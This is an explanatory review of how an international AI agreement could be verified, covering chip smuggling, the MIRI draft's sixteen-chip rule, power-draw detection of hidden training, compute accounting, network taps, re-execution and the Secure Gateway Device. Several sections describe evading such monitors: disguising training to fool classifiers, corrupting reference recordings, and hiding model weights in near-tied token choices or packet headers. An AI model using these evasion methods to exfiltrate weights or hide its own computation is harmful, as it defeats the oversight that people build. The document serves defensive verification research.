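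Customs statistics provide a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers this consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. The gap exists because exporters had a reason to hide the trade, while importers could declare the chips because selling them is legal in China. A state building a secret cluster would presumably keep the chips out of its own statistics too.

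For the same reason, smuggled chips are not necessarily hidden from the Chinese government, which could declare them under an agreement. If its register listed no smuggled chips, American officials would know the register was wrong. But if China declared 400,000 and kept another 500,000 secret, the declared number would still be well within Epoch AI's range.

Scher and colleagues argue, correctly, that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips and not on their share of the total. The share that predates a registry would shrink quickly, since Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing about 2.5 times a year. But a hidden cluster that can finish a forbidden run in a month can still do so after the rest of the world has bought ten times as many chips, and better algorithms would let it train a more capable model each year until its chips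 wore out.

Verifiers who track chips would still need to look for buildings that might house hidden ones, at least when an agreement begins. Supply-chain records limit how many chips a state could be hiding, and satellites limit how many it could keep in one place without being detected. A state that wanted to hide a million chips with fewer than 10,000 per site would need more than a hundred sites, each with builders and technicians who might reveal it, and would have to link several sites to train a large model. If the tracking of new chips worked, the search would get harder over time only if thresholds were lowered, because smaller sites would then matter.

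### The sixteen-chip rule

The MIRI draft would give each state 120 days to find every cluster with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s and gather its chips into declared sites that inspectors can visit. Chips in different places count as one cluster if fast connections link them or if they work on the same job. Large data centres could stay where they are, under private ownership. Owners of smaller clusters might have to send their chips to a larger site and use them remotely.

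Scher and colleagues set the cut-off at 16 H100s to match their limits on training. At half their maximum speed in a low-precision number format, 16 H100s need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP, above which the draft requires approval, and two years to reach the banned level of 10^24. Reaching the banned level with fewer chips would take even longer. In 2025, 16 H100s cost around $500,000, so the cut-off would affect few private individuals. A lower one would have been even harder to enforce.

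A cut-off of 16 chips is already hard to enforce. Scher and colleagues expect that sites with fewer than 100 chips may be quite difficult to find, and the cut-off is about 600 times smaller than the smallest site that satellites find reliably. For clusters this small, they rely on the state where the chips are located, which can require owners to report their chips, examine sales records, question technicians and send the police, while international inspectors watch. This could work well against a company that ignores the rules but, as Scher and colleagues concede, it works badly if the government itself is hiding the chips. The verifier must then rely on intelligence, whistleblowers and challenge inspections, which are visits to places the government did not declare.

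The rule also reaches far beyond the companies that build frontier models. It would cover anyone with three ordinary servers of eight H100s each in the same building, including many university departments. Scher and colleagues do not think requiring remote access is onerous, since cloud customers already work that way, but it might be for a hospital that keeps its own servers so that patient data never leaves the building. In the United States, the government might also have to compensate owners for taking their property.

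Scher and colleagues acknowledge larger drawbacks. Their agreement would give up useful AI capabilities, hurt industry and financial markets, risk exposing secrets to inspectors and create powers that an authoritarian government could abuse. They accept these drawbacks because they think a race to superintelligence could end in human extinction, and say that even a 10% chance of that would justify the agreement. Someone who considers extinction much less likely will probably think the agreement is not worth its drawbacks. The draft can also be criticized as too lenient, because it leaves the chips in existence. A state could throw out the inspectors and start training at once, whereas rebuilding a destroyed chip industry might take a decade.

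States can adopt consolidation without the rest of the draft, and they can choose a different cut-off. Scher and colleagues suggest one way to phase it in, with clusters above 100,000 chips declared in the first 10 days and those above 10,000 in the next 30, though they warn that delay gives states time to hide things. The two states in the running example could set the cut-off well above 16. If they required every cluster above 1,000 H100-equivalents to be in a declared site, a violator with a single cluster just below the cut-off would need about eight years to reach 10^26 FLOP, and most university departments could keep their servers.

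## Reading a chip's activity from its power use

Once a state has gathered its chips into declared sites, a verifier still has to find out what the chips are doing. One clue is a chip's power draw, which varies from moment to moment in a pattern that depends on the chip's work.

### Why training looks different

During inference, a model reads a prompt and then generates an answer one token at a time. Reading the prompt keeps the chip's arithmetic units busy, while the speed of generating the answer depends mostly on how fast the chip can fetch data from memory, so the two stages draw power differently. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how each weight should change and takes about twice as much computation as running the model forwards. An update then applies those changes. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*,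 found that training stands out most during this update. The update mainly moves data to and from memory, so the current dips briefly, with a distinctive mix of frequencies.

Training on a large cluster also produces a regular rhythm in power use. Thousands of chips compute at the same time, then stop to exchange results. Power falls by about 30% during each exchange, and the cycle repeats roughly once a second. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, propose looking for this rhythm with a meter on the data centre's power supply. They expect ordinary inference to have no steady rhythm, because requests arrive at irregular times and the software keeps regrouping them.

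Training takes about three times as much energy per token as inference because of the backward pass, and Rahman and Tajdari (2026) argue in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* that this difference is impossible to remove. But a verifier doesn't know how many tokens the chips processed, which limits how much this difference helps. A popular chatbot can use as much energy as a training run.

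### A meter that the prover can't edit

Nvidia's chips already measure their own power, temperature and memory use, but software under the prover's control reads the measurements. Gargiulo and Kulp point out that the prover could invent readings, or replay old ones from permitted work while the chip did something else. Better analysis of the readings would not reveal this. A current probe clamped around the power cable avoids the problem, because the prover can change its readings only by changing what the chip does, which usually slows the training.

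Somebody has to install an outside probe, protect it from tampering and probably stay on site. The probe might also reveal too much, since researchers have used magnetic and electromagnetic signals from chips to recover the structure of neural networks and even their weights. A state that keeps its models secret would have good reason to object to a rival's probe beside every chip. Taking fewer measurements per second may reduce this risk. When Gargiulo and Kulp cut the rate by a factor of 256, their accuracy fell only from 97% to 95%. Slower sampling could still leak sensitive information, though.

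### Two ways to interpret the readings

Scher and Thiergart described two approaches. In the usual one, the verifier runs permitted and forbidden work on its own chips, including training disguised in every way it can think of, and records the chips' power use. It uses the labelled recordings to build a classifier, a program that sorts new recordings into categories. The classifier then has to work on the prover's chips and against disguises the verifier did not think of.

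The alternative is a signature check, which needs no examples of forbidden work. The verifier records the declared workloads on the prover's own chips and later flags anything that looks different. A prover who wants to hide training must make it resemble one of those workloads, which should be harder than making it look unlike training.

The drawback of a signature check is that the prover must declare all the work its chips do. In the running example, states declare only training runs above 10^26 FLOP, so they would have to add inference, smaller training runs and everything else. An alarm from a signature check would also mean only that the work doesn't look like anything declared, whereas a classifier's alarm means that it looks like training.

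### How classifiers have performed

Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a probe to the power cable of one Nvidia H200, the chip in the running example, and measured the current about ten million times a second. They made 930 five-second recordings, which covered training and inference on 17 publicly available language models as well as 25 other tasks, such as sorting numbers. Their classifier first separated AI work from other tasks, then training from inference. It was right 97% of the time on models it had no examples of. Always guessing the most common category would have been right 55% of the time. However, their inference recordings included only the reading of prompts and not the generation of answers, which is a large part of what commercial services do.

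They then disguised the training in four ways and made another 680 recordings. In each test, they gave the classifier examples of the other three disguises but not the one being tested. It caught at least 99% of the training under three of the disguises and between 48% and 88% under the fourth. Adding a rule that detects the brief dip in power during the weight update raised the figure for the fourth disguise to at least 98%. Gargiulo and Kulp designed the rule to fix this weakness, so it might work less well against a new disguise. They also found that the disguises slowed training by 28% to 69% on the four models for which they give figures.

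Rahman and Tajdari used the chips' own readings instead of an outside probe. They collected nine signals once a second from nine types of GPU, over 1,404 runs and about 117 chip-hours. Their classifier was 98.2% accurate and wrongly labelled 3.1% of other work as training. When nobody was hiding anything, it was also at least 99% accurate on types of chip that it had no examples of.

They also spent five rounds alternately inventing disguises and improving the classifier. In the last round, when the attacker could study how the classifier worked, the existing version caught as little as 6% of the disguised training. After they added examples of other disguises from that round, it caught 43% to 87% of the training under a disguise not included in its examples. It caught all of that training once they added examples of that disguise too. A verifier would therefore have to keep its classifier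 secret and keep updating it, and a prover with a new disguise might still go undetected for a while.

The classifier did better when training used several chips at once, as any large run must. On servers with up to eight GPUs, it caught at least 99.6% of disguised training, partly because communication between the chips provided more clues. All of these results assume that the readings are genuine, and a rival state would have no reason to believe that without special protection in the hardware.

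### A test of the signature check

In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tested a signature check with a current probe and found no earlier study that had done so. He recorded 23.4 hours of current from one H200 chip. All the AI work used a small language model with 168 million weights. His reference recordings covered the declared activities of reading prompts, generating text and sitting idle. Software scored each five-second stretch of new data by how much it differed from the reference, and raised an alarm when the scores for three of five successive, overlapping stretches exceeded a threshold.

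On the test day, Kimpson hid 188 scored episodes of training, each lasting between five seconds and four minutes, in periods of declared inference. The check found all of them, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds. The median covers only 141 episodes, because an alarm was already active when the other 47 began.

The check raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for 8.35 of those hours. It generated text for 28 minutes, without a false alarm, and read no prompts on the test day. With so little data, the true false-alarm rate during text generation could be as high as six an hour.

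Kimpson also tried five kinds of disguise, and the check flagged at least 99.9% of the stretches that contained training. But he did not adapt the disguises to defeat this check, and he left out the kind that had worked best against the earlier classifiers. The margin was also thin, since the threshold was 0.629 and the hidden run that looked most like declared work had a lowest score of 0.658. A few stretches of declared text generation scored higher than that.

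A classifier built for the same chip did nearly as well, also finding all 188 episodes, with three false alarms during the 28 minutes of text generation. The signature check's main advantage is therefore that it needs no examples of training. Gargiulo and Kulp's published classifiers did much worse on Kimpson's recordings, although both studies used the same model of chip. One labelled all the declared prompt reading as training, and the other completely missed one of the hidden runs. Differences in how the two studies sampled the current may explain part of this, but a verifier would face such differences too.

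The signature check also flagged both ordinary computing unrelated to AI and a training run that produced no new model because it discarded every update. An alarm is therefore a reason to investigate but does not prove a violation.

### Loud and silent failures

The signature check can be no more reliable than its reference recordings, which the verifier makes while the prover controls the chip. The verifier uses some of these recordings to define what declared work looks like and others to set the alarm threshold, which must be high enough that declared work rarely triggers the alarm.

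If the verifier leaves out a permitted workload, the check raises alarms whenever that workload runs. In one trial without any idle recordings, Kimpson's monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle. He calls this a loud failure, because the monitor is useless but also obviously not working.

A more dangerous, silent failure can happen when the recordings used to set the threshold include work missing from those that define normal activity. The unfamiliar work raises the threshold, so hidden training can fall below it. When Kimpson deliberately set up the check this way, it missed all 188 hidden episodes and raised no alarms on declared work. A prover could produce the same result by training during the reference recording, so that the check treats training as normal.

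The verifier therefore has to make sure no training takes place during the recording, which is a smaller version of the problem the check is supposed to solve. Kimpson compares this to warhead verification, where inspectors can check a warhead against a template but first need to know that the template came from a real warhead.

The verifier can also run known training from time to time to check that the monitor flags it. Kimpson's working monitor flagged all such training, while the one with the badly set threshold flagged 0.17%. Passing this test doesn't prove the monitor works, because one with a slightly corrupted reference caught undisguised training but missed some hidden training. The reference should also cover several days. When Kimpson used a few minutes from a single run, the check flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days.

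### From one chip to a data centre

Kimpson's false-alarm rate would be a serious problem in a large data centre. If each of 100,000 chips raised one false alarm every 8.8 hours, the verifier would receive about 11,000 an hour. If each chip raised six an hour, the highest rate consistent with his text-generation data, the verifier would receive about 600,000 an hour. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier would have a similar problem. With an error rate of 3.1%, it would mislabel about 3,000 of 100,000 chips at any moment.

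These figures apply if the verifier treats each chip separately. A large training run occupies thousands of chips for weeks, so the verifier could ignore isolated alarms and look for many at once. If each false alarm lasted ten seconds, 11,000 an hour would mean about 30 active at any time, and a hidden run on 5,000 chips would be obvious. But this works only if false alarms are independent. A software update might change the behaviour of thousands of chips at once, and a test on one chip can't show how often this would happen.

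A test on a single chip also cannot show the rhythm of a large training run, because the chip has no others to exchange results with. Kimpson and his co-authors found that the training cycle on one older Nvidia A100 changed the chip's power draw by only a few watts out of about 370. Exchanges between chips should make training on a cluster easier to detect, but monitoring a data centre should be harder in other ways. A commercial service runs many models under changing demand, and the reference would have to include all of that work. A model with 500 billion weights is also about 3,000 times larger than the one Kimpson used, and its developer would have to divide it among many chips.

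Whole data centres have so far been studied only in simulations. Kimpson and colleagues generated artificial power data and searched it for the once-a-second rhythm. They detected at least 96% of unconcealed training in five-minute samples, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The meter has to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. This is much faster than billing requires but not technically difficult.

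The most effective disguise hid training in up to 73% of the samples. Combining the samples over a day still caught 87% of the disguised runs, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% per run. More worryingly, longer observation would probably not have helped catch 25 of the 200 simulated runs. However, in a small experiment, the disguise increased the computation needed to train a model to the same standard by 93%.

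This method may work less well in real data centres. Kimpson and colleagues based their model of training on published measurements, but they had to invent their model of inference and have not checked it against real data. Some inference also uses power rhythmically, such as when many servers process a large batch of prompts together. Some operators may also install batteries to smooth their demand on the grid, and the verifier would then have to put the meter between the batteries and the chips.

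### How much work could go unnoticed

Even a perfect training detector would not be enough for the running example, because the states may do smaller training runs without declaring them. The verifier also needs to know how much computation took place. In compute accounting, the verifier estimates the total work the chips did and checks that the declared jobs add up to nearly all of it. The verifier can't simply read this total from a power meter. Baker and colleagues note that a chip may use anywhere from less than 1% to about 90% of its computing capacity, and that this percentage has a complicated relationship to the chip's power draw.

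Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculate how much work a prover could hide from a power meter. The energy needed for one operation depends on the number format, the data and the chip's voltage, and the prover controls all three. On an A100, the most expensive operations they measured took about 25 times as much energy as the cheapest. The verifier has to accept any energy total that honest work could explain, so if the declared work was cheaper than it might have been, the prover can spend the difference on hidden work:

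hidden operations ≤ (declared operations × range of energy per declared operation + range of overhead energy) / lowest energy per hidden operation

Overhead is the energy the chip uses for anything other than calculations. The hidden work must also fit into the time that the declared work leaves free. The table shows the resulting limits as a share of what the chip could do at full speed in the declared number format. Each row also assumes the conditions in the rows above it.

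| What the verifier knows or assumes | Most work that could be hidden |
|---|---|
| Power use, and that the declared work ran in the declared number format | 116% |
| The energy cost of the declared work, from re-running it, and the chip's clock speed | 34% |
| Hidden work costs at least as much energy as running part of a real language model | 7.1% |
| The chip's overhead is that of a working chip, not a cold one | 5.9% |

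Figures can exceed 100% because the chip runs faster in simpler number formats. The limits are pessimistic because they assume that everything favours the prover at once. In a test under the top row's conditions, Kimpson and colleagues hid 41%.

The 5.9% is much harder to achieve than it appears from the table, because it requires a trustworthy reading of the chip's clock speed and no method of getting one is ready. Without that reading, re-running the declared work leaves a limit of about 100%. The measurements also come from a single model of chip, and nobody has extended the calculation to a whole data centre.

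Suppose that a verifier nevertheless reduced the blind spot to 5% of the cluster in the running example, or 5,000 chips:

- 5,000 x 4 x 10^14 = 2 x 10^18 FLOP per second
- 10^26 / (2 x 10^18) = 5 x 10^7 seconds
- 5 x 10^7 / 86,400 = about 579 days, or 19 months

The hidden run could take much less than 19 months, a wait that a state might find too long to be worth the risk. Kimpson and colleagues measure hidden work against the chips' theoretical maximum, and the running example assumes that chips achieve only 40% of it. A 5% blind spot on their scale would therefore allow two and a half times as much work, enough to finish the run in under eight months. Under the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP, a state could complete a forbidden run in six days even at the slower rate.

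A meter on the main power supply might not detect the rhythm of such a small run either. Kimpson and colleagues simulated hidden runs that made up as little as 20% of the AI load, and treated small training runs adding up to 5% as normal background. Meters on separate rows of servers would probably work better, because the same 5,000 chips could make up most of the load on a few rows.

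## Recording data traffic and re-running declared computations

A power meter can suggest that a chip is training a model, but it can't show which model or how much data the chip has processed. A verifier can check a specific declaration by re-execution, which means repeating part of the declared work and seeing whether the result is the same.

Users of one developer's AI models can already do something like this. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, publishes the weights of its Kimi models, and vendors run the models for paying customers. A vendor could cut its costs by storing the weights less precisely, which may make the answers worse. Kimi's Vendor Verifier helps expose this by comparing a vendor's answers with those of a trusted copy. Cankaya warns against treating the problem as solved in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, because the comparison works only if the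 tester can run the model on its own machines.

States are unlikely to give their rivals the weights of their best models. The rivals' verifiers would therefore have to check the work of models they aren't allowed to see, on chips they don't control, using records kept by the party being checked. Cankaya, who works at MIRI, has written or co-written the most detailed designs for doing this.

### Records that the prover can't rewrite

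Proof-of-learning, an early scheme from 2021, had the developer save the model's weights at intervals during training and keep the data used in between. A verifier could then start from one saved copy, repeat the training steps that followed and check that the result was close to the next saved copy. The check allowed small differences because repeated training rarely gives exactly the same weights. Other researchers soon exploited this tolerance, along with the verifier's predictable way of choosing which steps to repeat, to forge records that passed the check with less computation than real training.

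In 2023, Yonadav Shavit proposed a version of this approach for international agreements. Each chip would occasionally log a fingerprint of the weights in its memory, and the developer would later hand over a training transcript that explained the fingerprints. Because the chip made the fingerprints during training, the developer couldn't invent a different history afterwards. But the scheme relied on the chip to log them correctly, and a rival state may not trust the chip.

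The fingerprint in such schemes is a hash, a short number that a program computes from a file. Any change to the file produces a different hash, and nobody can work backwards from the hash to the file. A prover who hands over a hash has therefore committed to a record without revealing it. But a prover can hash a false record, so the hash's value as evidence depends on who computes it and from what data.

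Newer designs compute the hashes outside the chip, using a network tap on a data cable. Cankaya notes in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that operators can add taps to existing data centres, either where the cables leave the building or on the cables inside. The basic technology is already common. The German stock exchange, for example, uses 60 tapping devices to record and timestamp its traffic, partly because regulators require it.

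### From the cable to the verdict

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, Cankaya's working paper, follows a single chatbot answer through the whole procedure:

1. A customer's question enters the cluster and the answer leaves, over a cable with a tap on it. The tap hashes everything that passes, without separating this answer from the other traffic.
2. Both sides receive the hashes. The prover recomputes them from its own copy of the traffic, to confirm that the tap has sent the verifier nothing else.
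3. The prover keeps the traffic and writes a manifest, a list of what each group of hashes represents.
4. At any later time, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random. The prover must feed the matching traffic into a sealed computer cluster, along with the model and the settings needed to repeat the work.
5. The sealed cluster recomputes the hashes, re-runs the model and compares the result with the recorded answer. It can also check the work against the agreement's rules, such as whether the model is on an approved list.
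6. The cluster releases a pass or a fail. After a fail it may also identify the hashes of the suspicious records, but it doesn't release their contents.

Suppose a state answers its customers with a small model, declares that it used a large one, and trains a secret model on the chips this frees up. The recorded traffic is genuine and the hashes are correct, but when the sealed cluster runs the large model on the same questions, its answers don't match the recorded ones.

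A prover who can't produce the traffic behind a hash fails the check outright. A mismatch after re-execution is harder to interpret, because it could result from cheating, a software bug or a cosmic ray that flipped a bit in memory. False accusations could wreck the agreement if the verifier treats every mismatch as a violation, but accepting every excuse would let provers cheat without penalty. Cankaya wants the parties to agree beforehand on a series of investigations that ends in a finding of either malice or technical error, but doesn't specify what they would involve.

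### How many records to check

Repeating all the work would require a second large cluster, so the verifier has to sample. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, give the chance of catching a cheat. If a share p of the records is false and the verifier checks k records at random, its chance of finding at least one false record is:

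1 - (1 - p)^k

If 0.1% of the records are false, 3,200 checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one. This is true however much traffic there is, just as an opinion poll needs about as many respondents in a large country as in a small one.

In the running example, a state hides a training run by overstating its inference by 8% of the cluster's yearly capacity. If this made 8% of its records false, 39 checks would have a 96% chance of catching at least one. The 0.1% in Cankaya and colleagues' example would be about 1.3 x 10^24 FLOP a year on the same cluster, only slightly more than the limit in the MIRI draft.

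The formula counts records, though, rather than the computation they claim. A prover could put its false claims into a few very large records that a random draw would probably miss, so the verifier should be more likely to check records that claim more computation. The formula also assumes that re-running a false record's computation always exposes it. If a re-run exposed only half of the false records checked, the verifier would need about twice as many checks.

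The parties must also decide how much traffic each hash covers. Hashing every packet separately would produce an enormous number of hashes, while using one hash for a whole month would force the verifier to repeat a month of work to check it. A hash can also end partway through an answer. If each packet carries one token and each hash covers 150 packets, a hash might cover a 120-token answer and the first 30 tokens of the next one. The prover has to track where each hash starts and ends so that it can reproduce exactly that traffic.

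If a hash covers too little text, the verifier could use it to work out confidential text. A model chooses each token from a vocabulary of about 200,000, so if every token had its own hash, the verifier could hash the whole vocabulary in advance and look up each token. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that one specialised chip could guess most meaningful sequences of up to about seven tokens within a month. They recommend covering at least ten tokens per hash, and covering 100 packets per hash would eliminate the problem.

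Storing the recorded traffic is affordable. Cankaya and colleagues considered a cluster of 100,000 chips, each generating 2,000 tokens a second, with a wasteful format that adds about 200 bytes of overhead to every token. A year of traffic would fill 45,000 hard drives costing about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre.

### Inside the sealed cluster

The sealed cluster handles the prover's most valuable secrets, including model weights and customers' conversations. The verifier won't trust results from the prover's computers, and the prover won't let the verifier's computers send out anything the prover can't check.

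*A system overview* proposes placing at least three sets of computers from different suppliers inside the prover's data centre, one trusted by the prover, one by the verifier and one by a third party. Their only connections to other networks would be tightly controlled links for challenges and results. All the sets would receive the same inputs, and a result would leave only if their outputs agreed. If the verifier's computers hid part of the weights in a result, their output would differ from the others and nothing would leave.

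A rogue computer could still reveal one bit of information by failing on purpose, so the parties would have to agree on how many faults to tolerate. Even a few leaked bits could matter, because the verifier's computers would be working directly on the prover's secrets. But the sealed cluster might fit into three server racks, which guards could watch much more closely than a whole data centre.

Re-running a large model takes powerful AI chips, and neither state can be sure that a complex chip is free of sabotage. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip by altering the chemical treatment of its silicon, without adding any circuits. Cankaya would therefore have each party use a small, simple computer of its own to supervise the fast chips. The small computer gives a fast chip the question and the settings but withholds the answer that the prover declared, so a sabotaged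 chip can't just repeat it. The small computer then compares the chip's answer with the declared one.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative has a related plan, in which simple verification devices in ordinary data centres work with a separate data centre that both states have verified. The Initiative also considers putting the verified data centre on neutral ground, but the prover would then have to send its secrets abroad. A sealed cluster in the prover's own building would avoid this, but the verifier would have to constantly watch a site in a rival's territory.

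### Why an honest re-run can give a different answer

Computers round numbers, so the order of addition can affect the total. Suppose a machine keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds the result back to 1,000, and adding another 4 changes nothing. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,000 plus 8 rounds to 1,010.

AI chips keep more digits, but they also add far more numbers, in an order that depends on the type of chip, the software and how many requests the chip processes together. A model's scores for possible next tokens therefore vary slightly between runs. This rarely matters, but when two tokens are almost tied, the variation can change which one scores higher.

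Chatbots also pick tokens partly at random, but this is easier to deal with. The software generates its random numbers from a seed, a starting value that determines them all. A verifier who knows the seed can reproduce those numbers and work out which token the model should have chosen.

Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, measured how often an honest server's output differs from a re-run with the same seed. In four publicly available models, between 0.40% and 1.75% of tokens differed, and between 41% and 87% of complete answers contained at least one different token. A verifier who required exact matches would therefore often fail an honest prover.

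*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that allows for rounding noise. The provider declares the model, the number format, the sampling settings and the seed. The verifier then runs the declared model over the finished answer instead of generating a new one, so one different token doesn't disrupt the rest of the comparison. The verifier measures how far the provider's tokens depart from the expected ones and checks whether rounding could explain the difference.

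*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the test could recognise, within 300 tokens, a model whose weights had been rounded to four bits. Given one honest and one dishonest sample, it would rank the dishonest one as more suspicious over 99.9% of the time. If the provider also supplied compact fingerprints of the model's intermediate calculations, two tokens were enough. Checking is also typically three to ten times as fast as generating, because a chip can process all the tokens of a finished answer at once.

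Some earlier methods used only fingerprints of intermediate calculations. Rinberg and colleagues point out that a provider could defeat these methods by writing any text it liked, running the declared model over it and submitting the resulting fingerprints. The fingerprints would match the text even though the model had not generated it. A shared seed makes this much harder because it leaves the provider almost no choice of tokens.

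### Smuggling a model out in ordinary answers

The remaining choice can still carry a message. When two tokens are nearly tied, a server could pick one to mean 0 and the other to mean 1, and the answer would read normally. A state that had secretly trained a model in a monitored cluster could get the weights out this way. At two bytes per weight, a model with 500 billion weights takes up about a terabyte.

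Rinberg and colleagues studied how hackers could steal a company's model by hiding its weights in the tokens it outputs. Without checks, each token could carry up to about 17 bits of hidden data. On the largest model they tested, with 30 billion weights, their checking method cut this to less than 0.5% of the maximum. If a server sends out 1,000 gigabytes a day, stealing a one-terabyte model would then take more than 200 days instead of about one.

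The limit is a share of the traffic, so a busier cluster can leak more. Cankaya and colleagues convert it to about 0.1 bits per token and apply it to 200,000 chips that generate 400 million tokens a second. At that rate, a terabyte would leak in under three days. The cluster in the running example is half that size, so the same leak would take under five days. Both figures are worst cases, which assume that the cluster runs only inference at full speed and that the cheat controls every answer.

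False alarms are another problem. Rinberg and colleagues give their false-alarm rate as 1% in one place and 0.01% in another. Even 0.01% is too high if it applies to each token and a single suspicious token raises an alarm. At that rate, 250 honest answers of 280 tokens each would produce about seven false alarms. When Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues used the method this way, it raised an alarm in at least 98% of honest streams of 250 answers. Rinberg and colleagues had not specified how to combine evidence from many tokens, so this test covered only one way of using their method.

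Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues' monitor adds up evidence over many answers and gives more weight to a mismatch when the tokens were not close to a tie. If future traffic resembles the honest traffic used to set it up, the monitor has at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm. In their tests, it raised no false alarms and caught every simulated attacker who didn't know the seed, usually within 6 to 14 answers.

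However, a state that runs its own servers would know the seed and could limit its hidden data to places where the candidate tokens were nearly tied. The monitor caught all such attackers who sent 0.026 bits per token on one model, but on another it caught none who sent 0.030 bits, even after 250 answers. At that rate, the cluster in the running example could leak a terabyte in about 15 days if it were serving customers at full speed.

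The best solution would be to eliminate the variation. Cankaya and colleagues note that identical chips running identical software on the same batch of requests already often give exactly the same results. In April 2026, the Chinese developer DeepSeek released software that gives the same results even when the batch changes, reportedly with little loss of speed. The verifier would then need a record of these conditions and either matching chips or a very accurate simulation of them.

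One commenter on *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute*, the version of Cankaya's paper on the forum LessWrong, objected that exact repeatability would require developers to rebuild all their software and would slow down honest work as much as cheating. Developers would then have a reason to move serious work to unmonitored chips. A reply argued that repeatability is already normal under fixed conditions. DeepSeek's release supports the reply for inference, but the objection was about all work on a cluster, including every training run.

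### The Secure Gateway Device

Messages can be hidden outside the answers too, in the header that every packet of internet traffic carries. The header contains delivery information, such as port numbers, and the sender can choose some of it freely. If a customer's computer used port 5000 to mean 0 and port 5001 to mean 1, a thousand requests a second would carry about 10 megabytes a day. The timing and order of packets could also carry a message.

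Cankaya and colleagues designed the Secure Gateway Device to close these routes while hashing the traffic. It sits between the cluster and the outside world, where it receives incoming traffic after the outer encryption is removed and before the traffic reaches the servers. All data cables into and out of the cluster must pass through such a device, and a large site would probably need several. The device hashes the contents of the packets, including questions, answers and files, but not the headers, because it rewrites them.

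| Part | What it does | How the parties check it |
|---|---|---|
| Random number generators, one from each side | Supply numbers to fill the free parts of the headers | Each side commits to its number before seeing the other's, and the device combines the two |
| Active warden | Rewrites the headers and releases packets on a fixed schedule | Both sides compare its output with the agreed numbers |
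| Hash processor, which the verifier relies on | Hashes the contents and sends only the hashes to the verifier | The prover recomputes the hashes |
| Re-timer, which the prover controls | Forwards the hashes at set times, so that their timing carries no message | The verifier compares the hashes before and after |

Passive optical splitters make these checks possible. In the simplest kind, the glass cores of two fibres are fused so light entering one fibre leaves through both. Each side therefore receives an identical copy of what the other side's equipment sends, but cannot alter the original. A splitter has no software or circuits to sabotage, and inspectors can examine it under a microscope. With splitters, the two states do not have to agree on a processor they both trust.

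The prover could still send hidden messages out of the cluster by faking hardware failures and using the point at which an answer breaks off as a signal. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this would carry only about 1,000 bits a day from a cluster of 200,000 chips. The near-ties in ordinary answers could carry 40 million bits a second. The device also doesn't stop hidden radio transmitters or signals sent through power lines, and it doesn't limit secret messages sent into the cluster.

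The Secure Gateway Device is still a design. Cankaya and colleagues simulated it in software, and the simulation handled 39 million bits a second. They expect dedicated hardware to reach the speed needed for a cluster of 100,000 chips serving customers at full speed, which could send out about 8,000 times as much, since other researchers have built devices that rewrite headers at 100 billion bits a second. They think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months.

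### Work that leaves no trace at the boundary

A gateway makes the results of secret computation harder to get out of the cluster, but it doesn't prevent the computation itself. This is a serious obstacle for someone who wants to remove a terabyte of weights, but a researcher who wants to know which of two training methods works better needs only a single bit, and faked failures could carry hundreds of bits a day. Re-execution at the boundary would therefore do little to enforce a ban on research.

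The verifier still needs compute accounting to rule out secret work inside the cluster. Re-execution helps by confirming that the declared jobs took place, but commercial clusters also have idle periods. If 30% of the running example's capacity were declared idle, a hidden run on that capacity would reach 10^26 FLOP in a little over three months. Power readings could help show whether those chips were really idle.

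A hidden run also has to store its half-trained model somewhere. The verifier could supply random numbers, require the prover to fill all the cluster's memory with them, and then ask for some of them back. If the prover has kept anything else in memory, there won't be room for all the numbers. Cankaya estimates that this would take tens of minutes for the working memory of a group of servers, and hours for their solid-state drives. Amodo's *Memory Wipes* describes early experiments on a tray of H200s. One difficulty is that users can't see the details of the hardware's memory, and a small part of it may be impossible to wipe.

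For the running example, the biggest gap is that the tests by Karvonen, Rinberg, Ortega-Fernandez and their colleagues cover inference, while the agreement covers training. These tests could still help confirm that chips declared as serving customers were doing so. To check a declared training run, the verifier would have to re-run short stretches of it between saved copies of the weights, as in proof-of-learning, but with hashes that fix the records in advance.

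Training is also harder to record, because the chips exchange enormous amounts of data over the cluster's internal cables. The parties could put the whole training cluster behind one set of taps, which would record mainly the data going in and the finished model coming out. They could also tap the internal cables, probably copying only random samples of the traffic. Engineers don't yet know whether optical splitters will work reliably on the fastest of these cables.

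Cankaya wants a system that operators can install within weeks or months, using existing parts. In July 2025, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative judged that states could not yet verify rules about computations in data centres, but probably could after five years of serious effort. These timelines could be compatible, since designing a system and testing it against attacks until both sides trust it may take much longer than installing it.

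### The pilots

There is at least some agreement about what to build. Cankaya reports that most of the roughly 40 people at a workshop in Berkeley favoured combining monitoring devices outside the chips with a sealed verification cluster. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), which brought together more than 100 researchers and engineers in May, also included re-execution in its programme.

The most direct test so far is under way at Amodo, the engineering firm that supplied the H200 for Kimpson's power measurements. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes the pilot, which combines network taps with the DiFR test on a rack of H200s, but reports no results.

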